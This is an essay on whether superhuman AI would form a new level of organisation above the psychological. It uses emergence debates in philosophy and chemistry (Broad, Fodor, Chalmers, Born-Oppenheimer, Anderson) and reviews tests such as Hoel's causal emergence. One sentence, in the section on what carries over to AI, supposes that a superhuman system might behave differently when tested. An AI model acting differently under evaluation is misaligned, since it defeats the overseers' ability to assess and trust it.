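# Would superhuman AI be a new level of organisation above the psychological, and could human science understand it?

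## What would it mean for AI to be a level above the psychological?

The sciences divide up the world partly by level. Physicists study particles and forces, chemists study how atoms combine, biologists study living things and psychologists study minds. A level of organisation here means a set of things and regularities that can be described in its own terms, without tracking the parts those things are made of. A doctor can predict that an infected child will run a fever just as well without considering electrons. The terms at the psychological level are beliefs, goals, memory, attention and similar states of an individual mind. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry.

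The philosopher Samuel Alexander in 1920 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 each expected the series of levels to continue beyond the human mind, and greatly superhuman artificial intelligence is now the obvious candidate for the next one. The claim is that such a system would show regularities that talk of beliefs and goals does not capture, roughly as talk of atoms does not capture why a rabbit runs from a fox. Someone who asked what the system wanted, or what it had noticed, would be using the wrong vocabulary. The claim that human science could never understand such a system is separate and needs its own argument.

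### Levels and the usual order of the sciences

The familiar ordering owes much to the British emergentists, a group of philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes their view of nature as a series of strata, with physics at the base, then chemistry, biology, psychology and "possibly sociology". Each stratum has a more complex organisation than the one beneath it, and each has its own science. A special science, such as chemistry or economics, has its own concepts and laws for one such level.

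Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, gave the ordering a stricter form, with six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the bottom level must decompose into things on the next level down, and nothing may have a part that belongs to a higher level than its own. Mind has no level of its own, and psychology falls under multicellular living things, along with the rest of what animals do.

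In *Explaining Emergence*, Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997) instead name the physical, biological, psychological and sociological as the four primary levels, which makes mind a level but not chemistry. They treat levels as inclusive, meaning that the psychological rests on the biological and the physical and cannot change the laws of either. They also hold that the psychological and sociological levels arose in parallel and interact with each other, whereas life came after matter. They allow that levels nobody yet knows of may still evolve on Earth. What would count as the level above the psychological therefore depends a good deal on which list we start from.

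### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties or regularities that its parts do not have on their own. This definition covers almost everything, and Chalmers (2002) remarks in *Varieties of Emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. Most discussion relies on two narrower notions.

A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their laws, but can only be derived by working through the process step by step. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, trace this definition to the philosopher Mark Bedau. Chalmers uses a looser one, which requires only that the property be unexpected given the lower-level principles. His example, the Game of Life, fits both. In this simple computer world, each square of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on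 its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. The rules contain nothing about movement, yet a pattern of five squares called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Someone had to run the rules to discover this. Now anyone can predict that an undisturbed glider will move 100 squares along the diagonal in 400 steps, without computing the steps in between, and this makes the glider a small level of organisation.

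Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. A strongly emergent property could not be deduced from the parts and their laws even in principle. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not, he argues, work out what it is like to see red, and a world physically identical to this one but without any experience in it seems logically coherent. Many philosophers reject one or both of these arguments. What matters more for levels is what Chalmers says about everything else: a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. (Usage does vary. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, extends "strong emergence" to rare leaps that open a new kind of evolutionary system.)

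If Chalmers is right, the levels studied by the ordinary special sciences involve no strong emergence, except perhaps in the case of consciousness, and a level above the psychological would not need it either. If an engineer showed that everything a superhuman system does follows from its code, that would rule out strong emergence in its behaviour, but the system might still be a new level.

### Why each science has laws of its own

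Cooking reduces to chemistry in the simplest way, with each kind of thing in the kitchen matching one kind of thing in chemistry. The example comes from *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999). Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Their law follows from chemistry if we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and add a little about valences.

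In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that most sciences are unlikely to reduce like this. Suppose a special science has the law S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of the first sort bring about situations of the second. Reducing it to physics requires a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws", S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, which pair each kind in the special science with a single kind in physics. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The law covers monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. Fodor grants that every exchange is a physical event, but the exchanges share no physical description that a law of physics would use. The physics side of the bridge law would therefore be only a list of different physical kinds joined by "or", and the list would have to cover every currency that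 anyone could invent.

Such a list of alternatives does not behave like a kind that appears in laws. Fodor thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Economists therefore classify events in ways that cut across the categories of physics, so they can state generalisations that physicists have no vocabulary for. The account also explains why laws about money or minds have exceptions even if basic physics has none. Occasionally an item on the list leads, by physical law, to an outcome that economists or psychologists would not have predicted.

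Fodor thought that the kinds of two sciences very probably do not correspond, but this is an empirical matter, and he did not claim to have proved it. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the argument and denies that it refutes reductionism, which he takes to include the thesis that physics can explain every law of the higher-level sciences. This dispute matters less here than one might expect, because a level needs a description in its own terms, and the cooks still have such a description after the chemist has derived their law.

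Fodor pointed out that automata could satisfy the descriptions of psychology without having neurons. If any can, then probably vast numbers can, because equivalent automata can be built out of almost anything. A computer that believed, wanted and remembered would belong to psychology as much as a person does, so unfamiliar hardware is no argument for a new level. An argument for a new level would have to identify new kinds, meaning ways of grouping events that support reliable generalisations and cut across the groupings of psychology, as money cuts across the groupings of physics.

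### Two senses of "above"

Superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a system that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not count. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), compares superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. This picture is based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Human-level AI, superintelligence and a theoretical maximum that no computer can attain all lie on one continuum.

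This definition specifies what the system can do but not what it is made of. That is a problem for the comparison with chemistry, because "above" has two meanings. A molecule is above an atom in that it is made of atoms, while a chess grandmaster is above a beginner in that she plays better. The emergentist C. D. Broad, whose 1925 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, used the first meaning. He held that one order of things is above another only if every member of the higher order is made of members of the lower. He also required each higher-order member to have properties that no lower-order member has and that nobody could deduce from the lower-level properties and the arrangement of the parts. Superintelligence as usually described is above human beings only in the way the grandmaster is above the beginner, because its parts are processors, memory and learned numerical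 settings, not human minds.

A passing example in Oppenheim and Putnam shows how much the two meanings can differ. They assign a man in a phone booth to level five (living things) and the booth to level three (molecules). By the same rule, a building full of computers belongs on level three, one level below a bacterium, no matter what theorems the computers can prove. This list fits the comparison with atoms and molecules most exactly, although where it places computers could be a reason to want a better one.

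Today's AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, but that does not mean they consist of human minds. The people who wrote the training text are part of a system's history, not components of the system. Emmeche and colleagues draw this distinction for living things. Living matter evolved from inorganic matter, which is a fact of natural history, and every living creature also consists of inorganic matter at each moment of its life, which is a fact of structure.

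So the emergence of chemistry gives less support than it seems to for the idea that superhuman AI would be a new level of organisation. New regularities appear in chemistry because atoms in combination do things that no atom does alone, not because molecules are better than atoms at anything. Two agents can differ in ability and still follow the same laws, as chess grandmasters and beginners do when they forget things and get tired.

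A defender of the claim could respond in two ways. One is to look for a whole that has minds as its parts. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI systems among the possible routes to superintelligence, and they allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. If each instance has a mind, the collective is above the psychological level in the strict sense, though the minds beneath it are artificial. The other is to drop the requirement about parts and argue, in Fodor's manner, that superintelligence would bring new kinds with it. The resulting science might then be alongside psychology rather than above it. Such kinds might be found in the ways digital systems differ from the individuals psychologists mostly study, who each have one body and one stream of memory. A digital system can be copied exactly, memories included, and halted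 for any length of time, and its copies can pool what they have learned separately. We can't tell from a definition based on performance whether these differences amount to new kinds or only to odd instances of old ones.

In the strict sense, there is already a level above the psychological. Firms, markets and armies have people as their parts, and social scientists study them. John Stuart Mill held that the laws of society must resolve into the laws of individual human nature. Oppenheim and Putnam found this claim more vague than wrong. They argued that it depends on which concepts are included in "human nature", and that once these are fixed, only research can show whether psychology explains a given sociological theory. Whatever the answer, a collective of AI systems with regularities of its own would not be the first thing above the level of single minds.

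### A new level is one claim, an incomprehensible one is another

Whether a level exists is a question about how the world is arranged, separate from the question about human beings of whether their science could understand it. Fodor insisted that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and that they would still exist if brains were on the outside, where everyone could look at them. Chalmers once leaned towards the opposite view. In notes from 1990, he called emergence a psychological property because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. If the same were true of levels, the two questions could not be separated, and a mind with unlimited powers of deduction would perhaps find no levels at all. But the glider in Conway's Game of Life suggests that levels don't depend on the observer in this way, since its diagonal path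 is there for any observer, including one who finds it obvious.

A new level can still be understood. Broad believed that the laws connecting one level to the next were irreducible, and that nobody could derive them before observing an instance. He saw nothing mysterious in this. Once discovered, he thought, such a law was as good as any other for suggesting experiments, making predictions and controlling things. A phenomenon can also be poorly understood without being a new level. Emmeche and colleagues point out that nobody had a tolerable theory of electricity before the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, but that this did not make electricity an emergent property.

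However, the same paper suggests that an observer living on a lower level could not grasp the pattern that makes up the higher one. This is surely true of a cell in a body. But economists are parts of the economies they study and have learned a fair amount about them, so being part of a system does not by itself prevent an observer from understanding it.

The two questions therefore allow four combinations.

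| Would there be a new level? | Could human science understand it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Markets, which have people as parts and regularities that economists can state and test |
| Yes | No | A collective of AI systems whose dealings follow stable regularities, but only in concepts that no human being can form (hypothetical) |
| No | Yes | A chess program stronger than any person, whose moves people still explain by the piece it is trying to win |
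| No | No | A reasoner with ordinary beliefs and goals, whose arguments have more steps than any team of people could follow (hypothetical) |

In the last row, a system could reason at such length and speed that no human could follow it. That would not be evidence of a new level, because beliefs and goals would still be the right terms for describing the system. The boldest versions of the claim require the combination in the second row. It has no agreed example, and one would be hard to confirm, since anybody who could state the regularities in detail would already have understood part of them.

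## What does the rise of chemistry from physics show?

Scientists understand the step from physics to chemistry better than any other step between levels, so it is the fairest test of the comparison with superhuman AI. For most of the nineteenth century, nobody could explain why elements combine as they do. By 1930 physicists had an equation that applies to chemical combination, but philosophers still disagree about how much of chemistry it explains.

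### Mill, Broad and the archangel

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes can act together. When two forces push on a ball, the result is the sum of what each would have done alone, and Mill called laws of this sort "homopathic". He called the laws of chemical reactions "heteropathic", because their results are not the sum of the ingredients' separate effects. For example, sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid are both corrosive, but together they make salt and water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought that heteropathic laws supplement the laws of mechanics without replacing them.

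Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, argued that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know how its parts behave separately and a law of composition, meaning a rule for working out what they do together. We have both for a clock. Someone who has never seen one can predict how it will run from a description of its springs and wheels, because the rules that apply to them also apply to everything else. Broad knew of no such law for silver chloride. Chemists had to examine samples of it to learn its properties, because they could not have worked them out by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Broad concluded that the law connecting the compound with its elements was, "so far as we know, an unique and ultimate law".

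To set aside the possibility that the calculations were just too hard, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can carry out any calculation and see inside an atom. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could work out without a sample that nitrogen and hydrogen combine, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves in water. If chemistry is strongly emergent, he would need samples. In either case, he could predict how ammonia would change the nose and nerves, but not that a smell would accompany those changes. Chalmers makes a very similar exception for consciousness.

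Broad was more careful about chemistry than his reputation suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* presents him as denying that anyone could deduce an element's behaviour from the particles in its atoms, but the words it quotes come from his description of what would be possible if mechanism were true. He offered chemistry as the most plausible example of emergence, but said that he had no conclusive example and thought it very probable that all atoms consist of the same charged particles. His caution was wise, because physicists found the missing law of composition almost immediately.

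### The quantum account of the chemical bond

Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of quantum systems in 1926. Its solutions are wave functions, from which physicists calculate the probability of finding each particle in a given place. A year later the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the equation to the hydrogen molecule, which has two protons and two electrons.

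Suppose that two hydrogen atoms lie side by side. The natural description puts electron 1 around nucleus A and electron 2 around nucleus B. But electrons are identical, so the description with the two swapped is just as good, and the wave function has to combine them. If *a* and *b* stand for the wave functions of an electron in a lone atom at A and at B, there are two ways to do it:

ψ₊ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

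ψ₋ = a(1)b(2) − a(2)b(1)

With the plus sign, the electrons are more likely to lie between the nuclei, and the energy falls as the atoms approach until it reaches a minimum at the distance where they stay bonded. With the minus sign, the energy rises and the atoms repel each other. The plus sign also requires the electrons to have opposite spins (spin is a property with two possible values), which helps explain why a bond takes a pair of electrons and why a hydrogen atom forms only one bond. Heitler and London's simple wave function gives about two-thirds of the bond's measured strength, and more elaborate wave functions closed most of the gap within a few years.

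The calculation used only the ordinary attraction and repulsion of electric charges and the equation that already worked for single atoms, so nothing in it was special to the hydrogen molecule. A calculation for silver chloride would use the same equation with different charges and more electrons. Broad had said that no general law of this kind was known, and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin concludes that quantum mechanics refuted central parts of Broad's case for chemistry. Eric Scerri, a philosopher of chemistry, disagrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that chemists already had Gilbert Lewis's theory of the bond, which quantum mechanics deepened rather than overthrew, and that quantum mechanics still cannot predict which compounds will form. Scerri's history seems right, but it is compatible with McLaughlin's main point, because a theory of shared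 electrons can remain useful after scientists discover that the sharing follows from something more general.

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for the whole of chemistry were completely known. The only difficulty was that they lead to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". That difficulty is large, because the solution can be written as an exact formula only for the hydrogen atom and other systems with one electron. Chemists have to approximate the rest.

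This is because how many numbers we need to describe a system grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle has only two states, up and down, one particle needs two numbers, one for each state. Two particles have four joint states and need four numbers, and each further particle doubles the total. For 300 particles we need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Three hundred particles is a small system by chemical standards. One molecule of table sugar has 182 electrons, each with a position as well as a spin.

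No computer could store such a description, let alone solve for it. Chemists succeed anyway, because molecules normally exist in states much simpler than the general case, and good approximations take advantage of this. The archangel, who has no trouble with large numbers, could skip the approximations.

### Where the shape of a molecule comes from

According to *Reframing the Reduction Emergence Debate around Chemistry*, philosophers of science more or less agreed until late in the twentieth century that chemistry was one of the least problematic examples of reduction to physics. Doubts since then have mostly concerned molecular structure, meaning which atoms are joined to which and how they are arranged.

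A molecule of ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has the same atoms as a molecule of dimethyl ether, a gas used in aerosol sprays: two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen. In ethanol the oxygen sits between a carbon and a hydrogen, while in dimethyl ether it sits between the two carbons. This difference is how chemists explain why ethanol boils at 78°C and dimethyl ether at −24°C. Yet the full Schrödinger equation is the same for both substances, because it includes only the masses and charges of the nine nuclei and 26 electrons and the electrical forces between them. Brian Sutcliffe and Guy Woolley, in *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?* (2020), call this perhaps the most severe problem with the formal quantum description of molecules.

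In practice, chemists get molecular structure from quantum mechanics by using the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so nuclei move slowly and electrons adjust to them almost instantly. Chemists therefore first treat the nuclei as fixed in some arrangement and calculate the energy of the electrons around them. Repeating this for other arrangements gives a potential energy surface, which shows the energy of each one. The valleys in this surface are the stable structures. Ethanol lies in one valley and dimethyl ether in another, with higher energies between them. Chemists then let the nuclei move on this surface to calculate the molecule's vibrations.

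For most small molecules, the method's results compare favourably with solutions of the full equation, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject from physics to sociology. The philosophical objection is that the method produces a structure because the chemist has already assumed it. Sutcliffe and Woolley (2013), in *The Potential Energy Surface in molecular quantum mechanics*, argue that potential energy surfaces do not appear in the solutions unless the nuclei are held fixed. Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, add that a nucleus at rest in an exact place conflicts with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a particle cannot have both a definite position and a definite momentum. In their view, the nuclei's great mass does not remove the conflict. If the masses grow without limit,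 the energy of the nuclei's motion drops out of the equation, but their positions remain quantum quantities rather than fixed numbers.

Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024) reject this argument and hold that the Born–Oppenheimer methods are consistent and fully quantum mechanical. They read "clamping" the nuclei as a formal step in building a solution, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the nuclei are at rest. This seems a fair account of how the method is used. But Lombardi and colleagues never doubted the method's usefulness, and they say their main objection concerns symmetry. Electrical forces have no preferred direction, and the solutions of the full equation have symmetries that actual molecules lack. A molecule of hydrogen chloride has a hydrogen end and a chlorine end, and chemists need that asymmetry to explain why it is an acid. This problem arises from the exact equation,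 so a better understanding of the approximation can't solve it.

The philosopher Robin Hendry draws the boldest conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, he compares the exact equation, which contains only masses, charges and electrical forces, with the equations that chemists actually solve, which already contain a structure. If the exact equation cannot tell ethanol from dimethyl ether, he reasons, then the physics of the parts does not settle the structure, and the whole molecule constrains how its own electrons and nuclei move. This is strong emergence, and Hendry accepts what follows from it, namely that some physical events have no complete physical cause. Scerri replies that Hendry has identified a feature of theories and not of molecules. (Scerri is no friend of complete reduction himself. He complains that the approximate methods depend on ad hoc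 assumptions and on experimental data.)

Hendry's argument from ethanol and dimethyl ether looks weaker than his argument from symmetry. Laws usually don't determine which of the arrangements they permit occurs. Newton's law of gravity is the same whether a star has eight planets or two, and we don't conclude that orbits are strongly emergent. A flask may contain ethanol because yeast made it, and the ethanol may remain ethanol because a molecule would need a great deal of energy to cross into the ether's valley. Hendry could answer that the valleys belong to the approximation, which would return the dispute to his argument from symmetry.

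### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson discussed the symmetry of molecules in his short 1972 essay "More Is Different". His first example was ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. A molecule fixed in that shape would carry more negative charge at one end than at the other. In ammonia, however, the nitrogen atom passes through the base and back tens of billions of times a second. A molecule in a stationary state, meaning one that does not change with time, is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted form, so neither end carries more negative charge than the other.

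Heavier molecules flip more slowly, and one as large as a sugar does not flip in any time that matters. It keeps the left- or right-handed form in which a living thing made it. The equation for the sugar is as symmetrical as the equation for ammonia, but the sugar molecule is lopsided. Anderson explained this by the molecule's size and history, without any new force. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and his larger examples, crystals and superconductors, show it in systems with enormous numbers of particles.

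Anderson accepted reductionism in the sense that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who has those laws can use them to reconstruct the world. He ordered the sciences so that what each one studies obeys the laws of the one before, with chemistry after the physics of many particles and the social sciences after psychology. He insisted that no science on the list is merely an application of the one before, because each stage requires new concepts and generalisations, and as much inspiration as the previous stage.

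Some systems are small enough for physicists to check this kind of account in full. An "artificial atom" is a tiny trap, often in a semiconductor, that holds a few electrons. *Artificial versus Natural Atoms* (Yannouleas 2026) reviews 25 years of work on them. The electrons' behaviour depends on the ratio of their repulsion energy to their kinetic energy. When the ratio is well below one, the electrons spread out like waves, and when it is above one, they tend to settle into a regular pattern, like a very small crystal. In a symmetrical trap, the exact stationary solutions are as symmetrical as the trap, but they contain the pattern in a hidden form, as though it were rotating, and an outside disturbance can pin it in place. Schrödinger's equation grew out of the idea that matter behaves as waves, yet here it yields particles in definite places that physicists did not build into it. Yannouleas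 counts this as weak emergence.

Electrons in a trap are much simpler than ethanol. For ordinary molecules, *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) found no rigorous and practical definition of structure that avoids the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, so Hendry's view can still be defended. But where physicists can do the whole calculation, structure has appeared without strong emergence. This makes weak emergence more likely for molecules too, though chemistry is a level of organisation on either view.

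### What carries over to superhuman AI

Broad's experience is a warning to anyone who expects that the regularities of a superhuman system can't be derived from its parts. He had good grounds for thinking that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from its parts, but what he took to be a fact about the world turned out to be a limit of the physics of 1925. Someone who claims that a superhuman system's behaviour could never follow from its code would have less excuse than Broad, because engineers wrote the rules by which the system runs.

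The order of discovery is more encouraging, because chemistry was already a large and reliable science before anybody had heard of electrons. Broad noted that some of the people who advanced it scoffed at the idea that all the elements are made of one kind of stuff. Even in 1925, he thought, chemists who accepted the electron theory could hardly use it. Chemists found their laws by changing one constituent of a compound at a time and comparing the results. People could look for regularities in a superhuman system's behaviour in a similar way, by copying the system, changing one thing and running it again, before anyone had explained how its millions of numerical settings produce that behaviour. Unlike silver chloride, though, a superhuman system might behave differently because someone is testing it.

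AI also reverses the order in which we learn about the two levels. Chemists knew the higher level well and had to guess at the lower one, whereas engineers can read every number inside an AI system but may have no science of what the whole system does. Their position resembles Dirac's in 1929, and the dispute over molecular structure suggests what they would lack. *Molecule-specific Uncertainty Quantification in Quantum Chemical Studies* (2021) describes a complete quantum treatment of a molecule as yielding a list of energies with no direct relation to any structure. A chemist who had only that list would have correct answers but no structure to reason about. In practice, chemists use what they already know about a substance to decide which arrangements of nuclei to calculate. A full record of an AI system's internal operations might be just as hard to use for someone who doesn't know what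 to look for in it.

The engineers have one advantage over Dirac. Nobody can solve the exact equation for a sugar molecule, but anyone with the right hardware can run an AI system and see what it does. They would learn how it behaves case by case, but they would not have a general law.

Chemistry is also useful because its laws are much easier to use than those of the physics beneath it. The rule that molecules with an oxygen–hydrogen group cling together explains why ethanol is a liquid at room temperature, and a student can learn it in a minute. Such short cuts work because nuclei are much heavier than electrons and so move much more slowly. The Born–Oppenheimer approximation relies on this difference, and *Emergence* presents it as one case of a general method for systems with a fast part and a slow part. If protons were as light as electrons, we could not expect molecules to have such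 definite shapes.

It is not obvious what would let us ignore the internal detail of a superhuman AI when describing its overall behaviour. Ellis (2005), in *Physics and the Real World*, holds that the laws of complex systems are largely independent of the physics below, which is why biologists can ignore quantum field theory. But he also observes that we have reliable laws of behaviour in physics and chemistry, though not in psychology or sociology. Anyone who claims that such an AI is a new level would therefore have to show that its internal detail can be ignored, whether because some of its processes are much slower than others or for another reason. There are formal tests for this. A system too complicated to follow in detail might also have no simple laws of overall behaviour.

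The biggest difference between the two cases is the investigator's position. Chemists are made of molecules, but they study atoms and molecules from outside both levels, using human minds, laboratories and several centuries of other people's results. Their success shows that humans can understand two levels well below the level of mind, along with much of the relation between them. With superintelligence, human investigators would be at the lower of the two levels, and chemistry offers no example of this because atoms cannot study molecules.

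Atoms have no minds, so their inability to understand molecules is no evidence either way about whether people could understand a superhuman system. Broad introduced his archangel to ask how much of chemistry a superhuman intelligence could deduce. In the case of AI, people would be studying something more like the archangel, and they would have the same limited powers of calculation that prevent them from solving the exact equation for a sugar molecule.

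## How could one tell that a new level exists?

The success of chemistry is good evidence that molecules form a level. Nobody has a comparable science of superhuman AI, so anyone who claims that it would be a new level needs to say in advance what evidence would show this. Researchers in complexity science and information theory have proposed several tests. Each compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, made by grouping many detailed states into fewer broad ones. This grouping is called coarse-graining. Temperature is an example, because countless arrangements of molecules all count as 20°C.

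### A short description that makes the detail unnecessary

A physicist would need the positions and momenta of about 10²⁵ molecules to follow a glass of water molecule by molecule. An engineer predicting how the water will flow through a pipe uses its density, pressure and speed, and knowing where each molecule is would hardly improve her prediction. Fluid dynamics is an effective theory, meaning a compact description of one level that predicts well while ignoring the detail beneath it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that every claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that is far shorter than the detailed one and predicts the system's behaviour without using the detail.

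They also list five conditions, at least some of which should hold. The system may reorganise itself as it grows, or change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. It may use compressed representations internally, or a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities. What it learns from one task may carry over to others.

Computers complicate the test because every engineered system has some level of this kind. A programmer can predict what a spreadsheet will do without thinking about electrons, but only because the computer's designers made that possible. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce something that nobody put there, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form a quartz crystal that generates a voltage under pressure. "Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in brains, economies and AI systems, which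 absorb structure from a complex environment while their parts change individually. Impressive behaviour in a knowledge-in system does not by itself show emergence, since training may in effect have programmed it in. An investigator also has to look inside the system and find the broad variables that produce the behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues apply this standard to large language models, which learn from text to predict the next word. Other researchers have claimed emergence in these models because some abilities appeared suddenly as the models grew (though not everyone accepts that the jumps are real), because the models could do things that nobody had trained them to do, or because they seemed to contain an internal model of the world. Krakauer and colleagues find all three kinds of evidence provocative but incomplete. Their most suggestive example is a network that was trained only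 on legal moves in the board game Othello and formed a representation of the board. However, a later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. They add that the more of the world language already captures, the weaker any claim of emergence becomes. A large enough model could match its training data detail by detail without forming a coarse-grained picture of the world.

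Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if it succeeds at a task because new coarse-grained representations have formed inside it. Emergent intelligence is the use of such representations to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity and, with small changes, for electric charge and sound. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but it can't adapt its procedures to a new kind of problem. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven.

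That verdict dates from September 2025, and much of its evidence comes from older and smaller models, so it is a poor guide to later systems, let alone superhuman ones. It also leaves open whether a new level exists. Emergent intelligence requires the system itself to use a compact theory, whereas a level requires only that a compact theory of the system exists. A gas contains no theory, yet the gas laws describe it. Similarly, a superhuman system that solved every problem by brute force would fail the test for emergent intelligence, but its behaviour might still follow simple laws.

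Their remark that everyday psychology is a successful effective theory is more useful for our question. We can predict one another's behaviour fairly well from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons, and we can change it by appealing to those beliefs and desires. Krakauer and colleagues describe research in which monkeys and people learned pairs of symbols that depended on a hidden context. Trial and error slowly produced a particular pattern of activity across many neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. In people, spoken instructions produced the same pattern within minutes. A proposed new level in an AI system should offer variables that let us predict and change the system's behaviour about as well as beliefs and desires let us predict and change people's.

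The effective-theory test, though, sets no threshold for how short the description has to be or how much accuracy we may give up to get it. Other researchers have tried to quantify the comparison.

### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures how much difference a system's present state makes to its next one. Imagine putting the system into each of its possible states equally often and recording what state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the number of bits that the starting state then provides about the next state, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers:

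EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the starting state)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description of a system has more effective information than the detailed one.

A four-state system is enough to show how this can happen. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each. Once in state 4, it stays there. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for this case, which we can check by hand.

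If we start the system in each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so our uncertainty about it is log₂4 = 2 bits. If we then learn that the system started in state 4, no uncertainty remains. If we learn that it started in one of the other states, three outcomes are still equally likely, which leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

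We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If we start in A half the time and in B half the time, we have one bit of uncertainty about the next state, and learning the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits more than in the detailed description.

The detailed description does worse because it distinguishes between states, such as 1 and 2, when the difference has no effect on what happens next. Hoel compares grouping to an error-correcting code, which uses only signals that the receiver can tell apart on a noisy line. The gap between the two descriptions grows with the number of wandering states. If there were 999 of them and one that stayed put, the detailed description would have only about 0.01 bits, while the grouped description would still have one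 bit.

Grouping can also raise effective information in a system without randomness. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates that follows fixed rules, in which effective information rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits after grouping because many different states of the network lead to the same next state. This matters for AI because a computer program can run without randomness.

A bad grouping lowers the number of bits. If we group states 1 and 2 together and states 3 and 4 together, the four-state system has only 0.08 bits. To find causal emergence, we therefore have to search for the best grouping, and the number of possible groupings rises from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for twenty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this search by measuring redundancy in the detailed description itself. States 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects, so the four states provide only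 two distinct ways of influencing the future, and the method detects this without needing a grouping. According to *Emergence*, one team has also applied causal emergence to real data, analysing networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species.

### Is the gain real?

In 2017 the computer scientist Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain comes from a change in the weights. In the detailed description of the four-state system, we start in states 1, 2 and 3 three quarters of the time, but in the grouped description we start in A, which consists of the same three states, only half the time. If we give A a weight of three quarters and B a weight of one quarter, to match the detailed description, the grouped system has 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. Aaronson pointed out that knowing the detailed state can never make us worse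 at predicting the future, because we can always work out the broad state from it.

This is clearly right about prediction, and it means that causal emergence is no argument against reductionism. Hoel's defence is that we should judge each description by experiments that make sense at its own level. For example, someone testing a light switch tries "on" and "off" equally often, rather than weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. This seems a reasonable account of what experimenters do, but it makes the size of the gain depend partly on how we choose experiments.

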